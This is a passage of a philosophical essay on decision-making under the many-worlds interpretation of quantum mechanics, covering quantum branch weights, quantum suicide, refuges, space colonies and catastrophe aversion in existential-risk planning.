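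To exclude those as well, we would have to extend diachronic consistency to shared uncertainty. Wallace's reply to another rival suggests how. In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga described a student who prefers physics to history but likes the idea of studying physics in half the branches and history in the other half. Wallace asks what stops the history student from switching to physics, since this would not harm her counterpart who already studies it. If she would switch, she conflicts with her earlier self; otherwise, she must value history more when this process chooses it, which makes history chosen this way a different reward. The same argument applies to a student who would like an ordinary coin to decide.

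A government that splits its branches between policies A and B is in the same position. In the branches that get B, which carry half the weight, officials could raise their own chance of survival from 50% to 60% by switching to A. If they care only about their own branch, they will switch, so the earlier government has a reason to stop them, perhaps by making the decision irreversible.

The officials might instead keep to B because they still want somebody to survive somewhere, and switching would lower the chance of that from 80% to 60%. But then they are accepting a higher risk of death because of a fact about branches they can never affect or observe. Wallace's axioms do not allow this, because they make a successor's preferences depend only on the state of her own branch. His critics dispute that restriction.

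### Degrees of care

Ordinary decision theory deals with uncertainty, but a believer in many worlds may know exactly what will happen. According to Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, someone about to measure a particle's spin should be certain that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down", but she still has to decide how much each successor's interests count. Greaves therefore interprets the quantum weights as degrees of care. This "caring measure" plays the role in decisions that probability plays for someone with only one future.

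In Greaves's example, a woman must decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her spin-up successor has to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor gets chocolate. If she does not sign, nobody eats anything. Let chocolate be worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If the spin-down branch has 70% of the weight, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she should sign. If it has 30%, signing is worth −0.4, so she should not. Someone who only wanted at least one successor to get chocolate would sign in both cases, and even if the chocolate branch had a millionth of the weight.

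Greaves does not think anyone can prove that we must care about branches in proportion to their weight. An earlier version of the proof relied on measurement neutrality, the axiom that it makes no difference how one carries out a measurement. Different methods can produce different patterns of branching, and a person who cares about those patterns has no independent reason to accept the axiom. Wallace's later proof uses branching indifference, which excludes much the same concerns. Greaves proposes instead that we treat caring in proportion to weight as close to a basic principle, partly because the suggested alternatives turn out to be unworkable.

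She compares caring about weight with caring about one's own future. If a person over time is just a series of stages with the right causal and structural connections, people can ask why they should care about their later stages. Perhaps the only explanation is evolutionary, since creatures that neglected their future stages died out. In the same way, she says, people can consistently refuse to care about weight. They will tend to die out in the high-weight branches, but that won't trouble them. A civilisation that three times accepts survival in only a thousandth of its remaining weight will exist in a billionth of its original weight, yet it will count this as no loss if it measures risk by the chance that some branch survives.

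Greaves also considers preferences that rank whole quantum states in an arbitrary order. These are consistent, but she thinks their proper counterpart in a single world is an arbitrary ranking of lotteries, which decision theory already rules out. On this comparison, caring only whether some branch survives is like being indifferent between certain survival and a one in a trillion chance of it, an attitude hardly anyone would defend in a single world.

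### If every branch is real

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, replies that the comparison leaves out the main difference, which is that every result of a lottery exists if there are many worlds, but only one exists if there is a single world. Many worlds therefore give people something new to have preferences about, the whole distribution of results. Rationality concerns how people pursue what they care about, and Price holds that it does not require them to care only about what happens within branches. Even "maximise the weighted sum" is a rule for ranking whole distributions, and a person who already ranks them differently would be irrational to follow it.

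Price illustrates this with an accident at Bondi Beach. A shark bites off his right leg, and a clinic offers to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it. There is a small risk that he will lose the other leg or die, but accepting seems reasonable. Then he learns that the surgeons actually copy his whole body, remove the copy's good right leg and give it to him. His legless twin wakes up in another ward, complains, and is shown the consent form on which "he" accepted the risk of being the one to wake up there. Price is much less happy with this. He says it would not comfort him to know that he will certainly be the one with two legs, or that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

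Price explains that in the ordinary case, people disregard the unlucky patient because he probably will not exist. A patient on a low-weight branch certainly exists, so that reason does not apply, and Price thinks defenders of the weighted sum have not supplied another.

Greaves suggested that choices between branches differ from choices between people because all the successors are the agent herself. Price answers with a man who must choose between options that will affect a group of children and wants to maximize their total happiness. If he learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them, he doesn't need to work out which one. His choice should depend on whom he cares about when he decides. Price's answer seems especially strong for human extinction, where nearly everyone at stake is someone other than the decision-maker.

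Price then challenges the axioms with a case about inheritance. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will makes six children better off and none worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unjust. If the children stand for branches, this is a counterexample to the strict part of diachronic consistency. Measuring risk by the chance that any branch survives violates the same axiom in the rescue case.

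But the two cases violate the axiom for different reasons. In Price's inheritance example, a gain for some counts against the plan because it is unequal. For someone who cares only whether anybody survives, a further surviving branch adds nothing. Price's example can therefore weaken the case for the axiom without making it plausible that the second rescue is worthless.

The same is true of the principles Price suggests for choices between branches. One is that we should not knowingly let any descendant fall below a certain floor, at least not for the sake of modest benefits to others. Another is that unequal good luck is much less objectionable than unequal bad luck. For example, a believer in many worlds might enter a lottery because most of her descendants make a trivial sacrifice and one is certain to win the jackpot. Price also mentions trading quantity for quality, as in quantum Russian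 roulette, where a quantum event decides who dies.

If the floor is survival, the floor principle favours policy A everywhere, which is twice as likely as an even split to save every branch. The lottery principle resembles the measure that counts the chance of any survivor, since it values a guaranteed winner. But people who lose a lottery lose the price of a ticket, whereas people in the losing branches of a split over extinction die. Of the three principles, only the one that trades quantity for quality permits deaths on that scale, and it does so for the sake of better lives, not just to ensure that someone survives.

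Price also defends treating every result of non-zero weight as having the same kind of claim, without comparing the claims numerically. This avoids having to count branches. But it would give little guidance about extinction, because nearly every available act leaves some branches with survivors and some without.

### Can different utilities meet the objection?

Wallace replies that much of what Price wants requires only a different utility function. Suppose a holiday is worth 1, staying at home 0, and death in a plane crash −1,000,000. The holiday is worth taking if the crash has less than about a millionth of the quantum weight. Someone disturbed by the fact that a real successor will die can value the crash at −10,000,000 instead, and should fly only if it has less than about a ten-millionth. This makes her choices more cautious, but she still weighs branches by their quantum weight. Wallace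 says he feels no inclination to make this change himself.

If Price means that no gain could justify the suffering, however low the weight of the branch where it occurs, his preferences conflict with continuity. He would then prefer staying at home to a holiday with any weight of disaster, and flying would have to be infinitely bad compared with staying at home.

Changing the utilities can represent preferences about how well each successor fares, but not a concern for the chance that anyone survives, because there the value of saving one branch depends on whether people survive in another. For this case Wallace has to rely on diachronic consistency, and Price thinks the axioms beg the question against anyone who cares about all the branches taken together. Neither side can settle the matter by logic alone. People with such preferences can rank their options consistently at any one time,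 but they have to expect their own successors to object, and sometimes have to override them.

Other critics have examined the proof itself. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) checks the formal steps, identifies some problems and suggests corrections. A 2018 sequel with the same main title examines the concepts and axioms, finds ambiguities in them, and denies that the result shows it would be rational to decide by the Born rule. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) argues that although Wallace proves that his assumptions imply the rule, the real question is whether to grant them.

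The 2018 paper also repeats a worry about circularity. Wallace uses decoherence to identify the branches, but decoherence separates them only if we may neglect very small amplitudes, and the usual reason for neglecting them is that they are improbable. Greaves notes that interference may be common between branches of extremely low amplitude. This is awkward for Wallace but worse for someone who relies on a surviving branch of tiny weight. If branches that small interfere, there may be no separate history in which anyone survives.

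### One dose for two patients

Papineau and Rowe (2023), in *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, agree with Wallace about weights and utilities. But they argue that many worlds should still change decisions in which people have unequal claims to something that cannot be divided.

Ann and Bill have a painful disease that lasts a year. Each week Ann suffers 6 units of pain and Bill suffers 4, and there is one dose of a drug that can relieve one of them for that week. Giving Ann every dose relieves 52 × 6 = 312 units. Giving her 60% of the doses and Bill 40% relieves only 270.4 units, but it is fairer. If the fairness is worth 100 units, sharing the doses is better by 58.4 units.

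Now suppose that the disease lasts one week and there is a single dose. Giving it to Ann relieves 6 units. A lottery that gives her a 60% chance and Bill a 40% chance relieves 5.2 on average. Some philosophers prefer the lottery because it gives Bill a fair chance. Papineau and Rowe reply that a chance is worth nothing to someone who loses. If Bill wins, Ann can reasonably complain that a merely possible version of her got the drug but she did not.

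If many worlds is true, both results of a quantum lottery happen. Ann's successors get the drug in branches with 60% of the weight and Bill's get it in branches with the other 40%, so the lottery shares the relief between them, much as alternating weeks did. The average relief is still 5.2, which is 0.8 less than treating Ann would give, but the fairness is now real and can make up for the difference. If we spread the 100 units of fairness from the year-long case evenly over 52 weeks, fairness is worth about 1.9 for one week, and the quantum lottery scores about 7.1, against 6 for treating Ann.

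The difficulty Elga's student faced also arises here. In the branch where Bill wins, the doctor can still give the dose to Ann. If she cares about fairness across all branches, she will keep to the result, because switching would reduce the total from 7.1 to 6. If she looks only at her own branch, and credits it with the full 1.9 for having held a fair lottery, she compares 4 + 1.9 = 5.9 for Bill with 6 for Ann and overrides the lottery. On these figures, the example works only if the doctor still cares about patients she can never meet, which would mean that Papineau and Rowe have accepted more of Price's view than they acknowledge.

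Papineau and Rowe's argument gives the quantum coin limited support by showing how the pattern across branches might matter to someone who accepts the usual weights. But the fairness comes from sharing a good between people with competing claims. If policies A and B each save everyone or no one, Ann and Bill live or die together, so a split does not make things fairer between them. It would do so if each policy protected a different population, such as a different city. They also stress that fairness will not always outweigh the lost benefit.

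### Counting instead of weighing

The obvious alternative to weighting branches is to value them all equally, but the number of branches is too vague to support that rule, as we have seen. It may still seem arbitrary to care less about the people in some branches, since all branches contain real people who cannot detect their branch's weight. But counting branches would have strange consequences even if their number were exact.

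Wallace gives an example in which a measurement has two results and one branch contains a reward worth r. If branches are valued by counting them, this is worth r/2. If the person who gets the reward then makes another two-result measurement, two of the three branches contain the reward and the value rises to 2r/3, although nobody has received anything extra. Similarly, if people survive in one of two branches, a laboratory in that branch could split it into 100 and raise the proportion of branches with survivors from 50% to about 99% without saving anyone in the other branch.

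Khawaja's *Conquering Mount Everett* defends a more careful kind of counting. It concerns credence, or how confident a person should be about which branch she is in, rather than how much value a branch has. In Wallace's example, the simple rule gives the first result a credence of 1/2 after one measurement and 2/3 after the second, although nothing has happened to cast doubt on the first figure. Khawaja reports an argument by Charles Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll that a bookmaker could exploit people whose odds shift in this way.

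The philosopher Simon Saunders has described a version that avoids the shift by dividing credence equally at each split, so the three final branches get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Khawaja prefers to count branches when a person sees the result. If she looks after the first measurement, she gives each result a credence of 1/2 and updates as usual after that. If she keeps her eyes closed until after the second measurement, she could be in any of three branches, and she gives 2/3 to the first result, which led to two of them. Her credence therefore depends on when she looks, even though the branches are the same in both cases.

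One of his arguments is that this rule makes credences as accurate as possible. A standard measure of inaccuracy squares the distance between each credence and the truth. If a person with closed eyes gives the first result credence x, the total over the three branches is

2 × 2(1 − x)² + 2x²

which is lowest when x is 2/3. But this total counts every branch's error equally. If we instead weight the errors by quantum weight, and the two first results had equal weights, the lowest inaccuracy comes at x = 1/2. The argument therefore supports counting only for people who already think that branches should count equally. Khawaja notes that one could put pleasure or money in place of accuracy, and the same choice between counting and weighing would then decide the answer.

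A person could also add up the value in every branch instead of averaging over the number of branches. Value would then multiply with every split. If each branch divided in two once a second, there would be about 10¹⁸ times as many branches after a minute. A pleasure postponed by a minute would count about 10¹⁸ times as much, and preventing an extinction today would matter far less than a trivial improvement a few minutes later. Real branching is much faster than that, so later benefits would always outweigh earlier ones.

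Carroll replies that worlds have a thickness as well as a number. A split divides this thickness, just as it divides weight, so the total value stays the same. Greaves similarly says that lower-weight successors are no less real, but that there is less of them.

Price does not see how a branch's thickness could matter morally. If someone exists and suffers, he asks, why should our concern depend on how much of her there is? Describing the weights as thickness doesn't answer him, because it doesn't explain why they should govern our concern. It does show how to add up value without treating every split as a large increase in population, and anyone who rejects it needs another way to do that.

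Counting branches equally, instead of by quantum weight, would also not support measuring risk by the chance that some branch survives. A person who thinks each branch deserves equal concern has a reason to save as many as possible, not just one.

### Averaging over the survivors

A different way to ignore weight is to leave the dead branches out altogether and ask how good life is, on average, in the branches that remain. If F is the surviving share, this criterion is

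A = (w₁S₁v₁ + … + wₙSₙvₙ) / F

and it has no value when nobody survives anywhere. It may appeal to people who think that nobody experiences a branch without survivors, so that such a branch cannot be bad for anyone. The formula in effect treats an extinct branch as exactly as good as the average surviving one, because adding a branch of value A would leave the average where it was.

Suppose someone destroys a surviving branch of weight w and value v. The average changes by

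w(A − v) / (F − w)

which is positive whenever v is below A. The criterion therefore approves of destroying any branch that is worse than average, even if life there is good. Each destruction raises the average, which pushes further branches below it. Take four branches of equal weight, with values of 100, 60, 50 and 10.

| Branches left | Average over survivors | Expected value | Surviving share | Chance of any survivor |
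|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 60, 50, 10 | 55 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| 100, 60 | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Averaging over survivors favors every step of the process until only the best branch remains. The chance that some branch survives gives no reason to object to the process, but at least it gives no reason to begin it.

Judging bets by the average over surviving branches also means accepting some terrible ones. Suppose the winning branches in the quantum version of Cowen's game had 1% of the weight instead of 51%. One round would cut the expected value from 1 to 0.02, but the average over survivors would still double. The odds of winning don't affect that average, so any bet that improves the outcome for the winners counts as worth taking.

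Quantum suicide is the same bet for one person. She buys a lottery ticket whose result depends on a quantum event and connects it to a device that kills her painlessly if she loses. If her present life is worth 10, her life as a winner 12 and death 0, and the winning branches have one millionth of the total weight, the device raises the average over her surviving successors from about 10 to 12 but lowers her expected value from about 10 to 0.000012. In branches with nearly all of the weight, her family and friends have lost her. If all of humanity were attached to the device, nobody in those branches would be left to mourn, but the loss would be much greater.

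People sometimes defend the bet by appealing to quantum immortality, the idea that a person who faces a series of quantum dangers should expect to find herself alive after each one, because no successor is left to experience the branches where she dies. Suppose she faces ten dangers that each kill her in half of her remaining weight. Every surviving successor will remember surviving all ten, but together they have only 1/1,024 of the original weight. Survivors would also remember surviving if there were only one world, and that would give nobody a reason to play Russian roulette.

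On Greaves's account, a person will see each result of a measurement to a degree that matches its weight. If one result kills her, the successor who lives does not gain that part of her future. She has less future than she would have had, and someone who cares about her successors in proportion to their weight should regard the death as a loss equal to that result's weight.

Miller and Turchin contrast a digit of pi, which is the same in every branch, with a quantum coin, which can land differently across branches. This limits even the prediction that an observer will find herself alive. If an unknown digit of pi sets off a bomb, quantum immortality could protect her only through some other difference between branches, such as a fault in the bomb.

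Survivors of such faults would often be in poor condition, which would lower the average over survivors. Suppose that when the suicide device fails, it leaves a loser alive but badly injured, with a life worth 2. If it fails in a thousandth of the losing weight, the injured survivors have far more weight than the winners, and the average over survivors falls to about 2, far below the 10 she started with. The bet raises the average only if the device fails in less than about one in four million of the losing weight.

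## When can one survivor rebuild what the others lost?

Survivors on one planet can resettle the others, which is impossible between branches. The chance that at least one member of a group survives is therefore a better guide to the value of a group of settlements than of a group of branches. The size of this difference depends on whether the survivors would manage to rebuild.

### A model with rebuilding

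Suppose there are N outcomes, and each survives with probability p, independently of the rest. Each survivor then has an independent probability s of rebuilding everything the others lost. An outcome leads to full recovery only if it both survives and rebuilds, which has probability sp, and all N fail to do this with probability (1 − sp)ᴺ. If a restored future is worth 1 and anything less is worth 0, the expected future is

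1 − (1 − sp)ᴺ

This formula suits refuges, because a hundred people in a bunker are a tiny part of humanity unless their descendants repopulate the world. It is too harsh on large settlements, whose people still have their own planet even if they never rebuild another. If each outcome holds 1/N of the total value and survivors keep their share when nobody rebuilds, the expected future is higher by

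p(1 − s)(1 − sp)ᴺ⁻¹

The table uses ten outcomes with a 50% chance of survival each.

| Chance s that a survivor rebuilds | Expected future if only rebuilding counts | Simple sum, Nsp | Expected future if survivors also keep their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 5 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.401 | 0.5 | 0.685 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.522 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

When s is 1, the first formula equals the chance of any survivor. When s is 0.01, it almost equals the simple sum, because two survivors would rarely both rebuild and duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of outcomes to 20 nearly doubles the expected future when s is 0.01, from 0.049 to 0.095, but adds less than 0.001 when s is 1.

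The last column runs from the expected surviving share, at s = 0, to the chance that at least one survives, at s = 1. Branches belong in the bottom row, so someone who maximises expected value can care a great deal about the first surviving settlement without giving the first surviving branch any special importance. If many worlds is true, she can use the model to value the settlements within each branch, then add up those values, weighting each by its branch's weight.

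Policies A and B have independent 60% and 50% chances of success. Splitting them between two halves of the branch weight gives an expected share of 0.55, which is worse than the 0.60 from using A everywhere. If two equally populous planets adopt one policy each instead, exactly one planet survives with probability 0.5, and its people have a chance s of restoring the other. The expected future is then 0.55 + 0.25s, so using different policies is better than using A on both whenever s is above 20%.

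Rebuilding has to be much more reliable to justify other choices. In the earlier example of ten outcomes with a 5% common cause, cutting that cause to 4% gave a better chance of any survivor than cutting each separate risk from 50% to 10%. If survivors keep their own share, cutting the common cause also gives a higher expected future only when s is above about 70%.

### What a survivor can restore

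Rebuilding can restore a population and perhaps a civilisation, but not the people who died. One survivor can therefore preserve nearly all the value at stake only if most of that value lies in later generations. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, repeats an estimate of at least 10¹⁵ future people, based on a 1% chance that civilisation lasts for the billion years Earth stays habitable. Eight billion deaths would be less than one part in 100,000 of that number.

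Gottlieb also discusses person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. On a strict version, creating happy people adds no value. If everyone on nine of ten planets dies, a person who holds this strict view has lost nine tenths of what she cared about, even if survivors from the tenth later resettle the rest. For her, settlements are much like branches, and she should judge them by the expected share of people who survive.

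Rebuilding also takes time. If a hundred survivors grow in number by 1% a year, they need about 1,800 years to reach eight billion. At 0.1% a year, they need about 18,000. Either delay is trivial in a future of a billion years. But Gottlieb cites another estimate that humanity's expected remaining lifespan is 87,000 years if natural dangers are the only threat, and the slower recovery would take about a fifth of that.

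During the delay, the survivors are exposed to the next catastrophe. Ecologists study the same problem in metapopulations, groups of local populations that can each die out and be replaced by migrants from the others. Suppose catastrophes destroy each settlement once every 10,000 years on average, independently of the others.

| Settlements | Average time to resettle a lost one | Average time until all are lost |
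|---|---|---|
| One | – | 10,000 years |
| Two | Never | 15,000 years |
| Ten | Never | 29,000 years |
| Two | 1,000 years | 65,000 years |
| Two | 100 years | 515,000 years |

Two settlements that can replace each other within a century last far longer than ten that can't. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* defines a multiplanetary civilisation as having at least two self-sustaining settlements, each advanced enough to settle other planets even if the rest disappeared. In its model, adding settlements lowers the risk to the whole civilisation, even if each settlement still faces a high local risk.

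### Refuges on Earth

A refuge is a place designed to keep some people alive through a global catastrophe so that they can help with the recovery. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, list the qualities a refuge would need. Isolation, secrecy, a self-sufficient food supply and permanent occupation would raise p by making the people inside more likely to survive. Seeds, tools, libraries and a founder population large enough to repopulate the world would raise s.

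Baum and colleagues' gold standard for a refuge is surface-independence, or complete isolation from Earth's surface, which is possible underground, underwater or in space. This isolation creates engineering problems. For example, an underground refuge has to get rid of its waste heat and may have to make food by chemical synthesis. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* considers islands, which are cheaper but only partly meet the standard because ships and aircraft can still reach them.

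In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) describes building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will be able to help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so without them. He reviews the catastrophes other writers have proposed and finds few that meet the last two conditions.

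| Effect of the catastrophe | Beckstead's examples | What a refuge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Kills people in refuges too | Alien invasion, runaway AI, some physics disasters | Almost nothing |
| Leaves plenty of people and resources | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Almost nothing |
| Damages the environment for a very long time | Climate change, nearby supernovae | Little |
| Kills everyone without special protection | A pandemic engineered to kill everyone, cobalt bombs | Possibly the only survivors, but such cases are hard to bring about |
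| Stops food production | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | A food supply that others can't seize |
| Breaks up the social order | A very severe pandemic or war | A coordinated group with the right skills |

A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation. Nobody is publicly known to have built one, and Beckstead reports doubts that the radiation could spread evenly enough to kill everyone. To kill everyone, an engineered pandemic would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples and the crews of submarines. Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive a social collapse. One in 10,000 would be about 800,000 people today, so a refuge of 100 would hold a very small share of the survivors and their skills.

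A refuge may add little to the chance of recovery when many other groups survive, but it could add much more if those groups might all fail for the same reason. Suppose a hundred isolated groups survive and each has an independent 5% chance of eventually rebuilding an industrial civilisation. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%, and a refuge with its own 50% chance raises that by only 0.3 percentage points. However, Beckstead mentions the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that technological civilisation depended on particular cultural practices in Europe and might never have arisen without them. If there is a 50% chance that Mokyr is right and that no isolated group could then succeed, the same refuge adds about 25 percentage points, provided that its people preserve those practices.

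That is a large proviso, since Beckstead says that even survivors who know Western science might never rebuild. The economist Robin Hanson, whose proposal Beckstead discusses, expects that a hundred survivors would have to return to hunting and gathering because they could not support an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. He would therefore populate a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. They would be well prepared for the first stage of recovery, but if Mokyr is right, they might be no more likely than the uncontacted peoples to reach the last stage.

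Estimates of the chance of recovery are little more than guesses. In a blog post for the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015), the writer thought full recovery from a global catastrophe significantly more likely than not but gave no model. That guess covers catastrophes of every size, most of which would leave far more people alive than a refuge could hold. It also concerns all the survivors together. If a hundred independent groups each have a 1.6% chance of rebuilding, there is an 80% chance that at least one of them does, so optimism about humanity's recovery is compatible with a very low s for any one site.

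There is somewhat better evidence that a refuge can protect the people inside it. Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a case study in which Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams conclude that China and Western Australia served as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. China shares land borders with many countries, so a refuge against a pandemic may not need to be remote. But COVID-19 left most people alive everywhere, and neither place had to rebuild the rest of the world.

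### Settlements in space

A settlement on another planet would be far more isolated than any bunker. Gottlieb says the usual argument for building one is that a catastrophe can cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation only if it affects every pocket of humanity. On this argument, settling space would make the pockets independent and so greatly reduce the chance that all of them are affected. He adds that no two pockets are independent for every danger, since a physics experiment on Earth that created a large black hole might also destroy a colony on the Moon.

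The argument also assumes that an unaffected group can survive on its own. A colony that needs spare parts from Earth would fail some years after Earth did, even if the catastrophe never reached it. *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, an earlier paper by Gottlieb, estimates the smallest self-sustaining population at about 5,000 people. Nobody yet knows whether people can reproduce reliably in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, and Gottlieb suggests that colonists might need to do so on rotating stations in orbit.

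Researchers disagree about which dangers would strike every planet. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that disease, war, tyranny and a permanent commitment to bad values are correlated across planets, while misaligned AI and vacuum collapse, a change in the basic state of space, would almost certainly affect them all. *Space settlement and the time of perils* accepts this for vacuum collapse but questions it for AI, which would need more than a sender to reach another world. *Security among the stars* agrees with Ord about AI and cites supervolcanic eruptions as a danger that settlement would remove at once.

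A rough calculation shows how much depends on these judgements. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Suppose half of that risk comes from catastrophes that would spare a colony on Mars. In a thought experiment, Gottlieb's earlier paper gives such a colony a 30% chance of success, which he calls conservative but does not derive. If a successful colony were sure to rebuild, trying to found one would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If it had a one in ten chance of rebuilding, the reduction would be 0.25 points. A reduction of 2.5 points would be a remarkable achievement, but a project that offered 0.25 points would have to compete with cheaper ones. Gottlieb himself says the case for colonies must face that comparison.

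Independence and the ability to rebuild can also conflict. Trade and travel between settlements would help one rescue another, but could spread a pathogen or a war. *Security among the stars* calls for settlements resilient enough to stop a local catastrophe from spreading, and acknowledges that this would make them less economically viable.

Greater distance has a similar drawback. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, so a rescue ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 17 years to arrive. A species could wait that long, but messages would take at least 4.2 years each way, which is too long for a shared government. Gottlieb reports an analysis of historical empires suggesting that a government cannot hold together if messages take more than about three months to cross its territory. The settlers would therefore develop their own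 politics and perhaps their own values. They might be the safest survivors but have little interest in restoring what Earth had lost.

### Bet-hedging in evolution

In many evolutionary cases, the survival of a few descendants matters more than a high average number of offspring. Suppose each seed of a desert plant produces four new seeds if it sprouts in a wet year and none if it sprouts in a dry one, and that wet and dry years are equally likely. If all the seeds sprout every year, they produce an average of two each, but the first dry year kills the whole lineage. If instead half of the seeds stay dormant each year and 90% of those survive, the lineage multiplies by 2.45 in a wet year and 0.45 in a dry one. The average multiplier falls to 1.45, but the lineage grows by about 10% over one wet year and one dry year.

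Biologists call this bet-hedging. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging – a triple trade-off between means, variances and correlations*, explain that a lineage can gain in the long run from a lower average number of offspring if this reduces the variance in each individual's success or makes individuals less likely to fail together. For a large lineage, the typical growth factor is roughly

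mean − (correlation × individual variance) / (2 × mean)

Dormancy mainly reduces the correlation, since a dry year no longer kills every seed. A plant that grew more slowly but tolerated drought would reduce the variance instead.

A population's expected size can grow even while its typical size shrinks, as Richard Lewontin and Daniel Cohen showed in 1969. Suppose a population multiplies by 1.7 in a good generation and by 0.5 in a bad one, with equal chances. The mean factor is 1.1, so the expected population rises by 10% a generation. But one good and one bad generation together multiply it by 0.85, a typical loss of about 8% a generation. After 100 generations, the expected population is almost 14,000 times its starting size, while the median is about 0.0003 times. As in the double-or-nothing bet, a few lucky histories account for the high average, and the population has only about a 10%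 chance of ending up larger than it began.

Now suppose the population lives in two valleys with independent weather and spreads out evenly between them after each generation. Both valleys have a good generation a quarter of the time, and both have a bad one a quarter of the time. The other half of the time, one has a good generation and the other a bad one, and the total grows by 10%. The population then typically grows by 0.7% a generation. If nobody can move between the valleys, each valley's population typically shrinks by about 8% a generation, and in the long run the total shrinks too.

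Independent weather in two valleys helps a plant species because migrants from the valley with good weather can repopulate the other. Nothing can migrate between branches, so the biological case for giving up some average growth does not apply to them. That case also explains only which lineages tend to last, not whether people should prefer a higher expected population or a better typical one.

### Rescue from another universe

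The model assumes that survivors in one branch cannot rebuild another. The trolley example in *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* allows such rebuilding. It values the quantum button at ten lives because the surgeon it saves can revive the other nine copies, which assumes that travel between universes is possible. If travel has probability t, the quantum button's expected advantage over the ordinary button is only 9t lives, though even a small t favours it.

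Even this smaller figure is correct only if help can come solely from within the ten universes. If travel is possible, someone from another universe might revive all ten copies anyway, with probability d. The ordinary button leaves everyone dead 90% of the time, so outside rescue adds 9td lives to its average, and the quantum button's advantage falls to 9t(1 − d). According to the post itself, the effect could be negligible if universes already differ a great deal. If some branches would survive without deliberate randomising, and their people could travel freely, d would be close to 1.

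Rescuers would also have limited resources. Suppose people survive in only one universe in a million, and each surviving universe could repopulate 1,000 others. Rescue would then raise the surviving share to about one in 1,000, and doubling the number of original survivors would double the final share. The expected share is again the right measure until there are enough survivors to repopulate every universe. The post similarly says that a higher proportion of survivors would speed up the rescue if nearly all universes were extinct.

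A commenter on the post gave a reason to think t is very low. If travel were easy, self-copying machines that formed by chance in one universe could have spread to all the others, and we would probably have noticed them. Their absence suggests that there are few universes, travel is extremely hard, or the machines have not spread far enough yet.

The argument weakens further when the post moves from the trolley to human extinction, because it replaces reviving a copy with repopulating a universe. Reviving a copy saves that person's life, but settlers who arrive on an empty Earth save nobody who lived there. For someone who counts only the people already alive, the quantum button loses its advantage even if travel is certain.

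Another commenter thought that survivors could bring back the dead without travelling. A computer would use quantum random numbers to create a mind, so that every possible mind, including that of each dead person, would appear in some branch. Each mind would have a tiny weight, but the commenter argued that cooperation between worlds could make up for this. Suppose John Smith died in one world and John Simpson in another, and survivors in each world use a quantum device to choose which of the two men to recreate. Each world then recreates Smith in half of its weight and Simpson in the other half, so each man has the same total weight as before the deaths. But this requires survivors in both worlds, because nobody can run the computer in a branch where everyone has died.

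## Is it worse when losses fall together?

We have a practical reason to care whether losses fall together, because losses that don't may leave survivors who can rebuild. Researchers who study public risk, meaning possible deaths among members of the public, ask whether it also matters for its own sake. For example, if two policies have the same expected number of deaths, is one worse because it might kill many people at once?

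Take 1,000 people and an expected loss of one life.

| How the risk falls | Nobody dies | One person dies | Two or more die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, not yet identified, is certain to die | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each person faces a separate risk of 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| A single event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 kills everyone | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% |

Each person's risk is 1 in 1,000 in every row, if a fair draw picks the victim in the first row. The figures in the second row are almost the same for any large population of N people who each face an independent risk of 1/N.

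Someone with catastrophe aversion prefers the first row to the second and the second to the third, while someone who goes by expected deaths is indifferent among all three. The chance that anyone survives is almost the same in the first two rows, because separate risks this small will practically never kill all 1,000 people. Catastrophe aversion is therefore broader than wanting somebody to survive, since it also applies to the difference between one death and three.

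Bernard and colleagues use utility functions to define when one distribution of deaths is more catastrophic than another with the same expected number. It is more catastrophic if nobody who thinks each further death at least as bad as the one before would prefer it. Power functions with an exponent below 1 express this attitude, and the chance of any survivor is their extreme case. A threshold can instead favour the more catastrophic option. Someone who wants at least 40% of people to survive will reject the certain survival of 30% for a gamble with a 50% chance that 60% survive and a 50% chance that nobody does. The expected share of survivors is 30% either way.

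### Fairness to individuals

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a common idea of fairness. He defined risk equity as a preference for spreading a given amount of risk more equally among individuals. *Equity and Public Risk* proves that anyone who has this preference and judges outcomes by the number of deaths must be risk-prone about that number, which means preferring an uncertain death toll to a certain one equal to its average.

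Suppose two people face independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4. A government lowers the first person's risk by 1/8 and raises the second's by the same amount, so that both face 3/8. The expected number of deaths is still 3/4, but the chance that both die rises from 1/2 × 1/4, or 12.5%, to 3/8 × 3/8, or 14.1%. The chance that neither dies also rises, from 37.5% to 39.1%. Making any two unequal independent risks equal while keeping their sum fixed has the same effect, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

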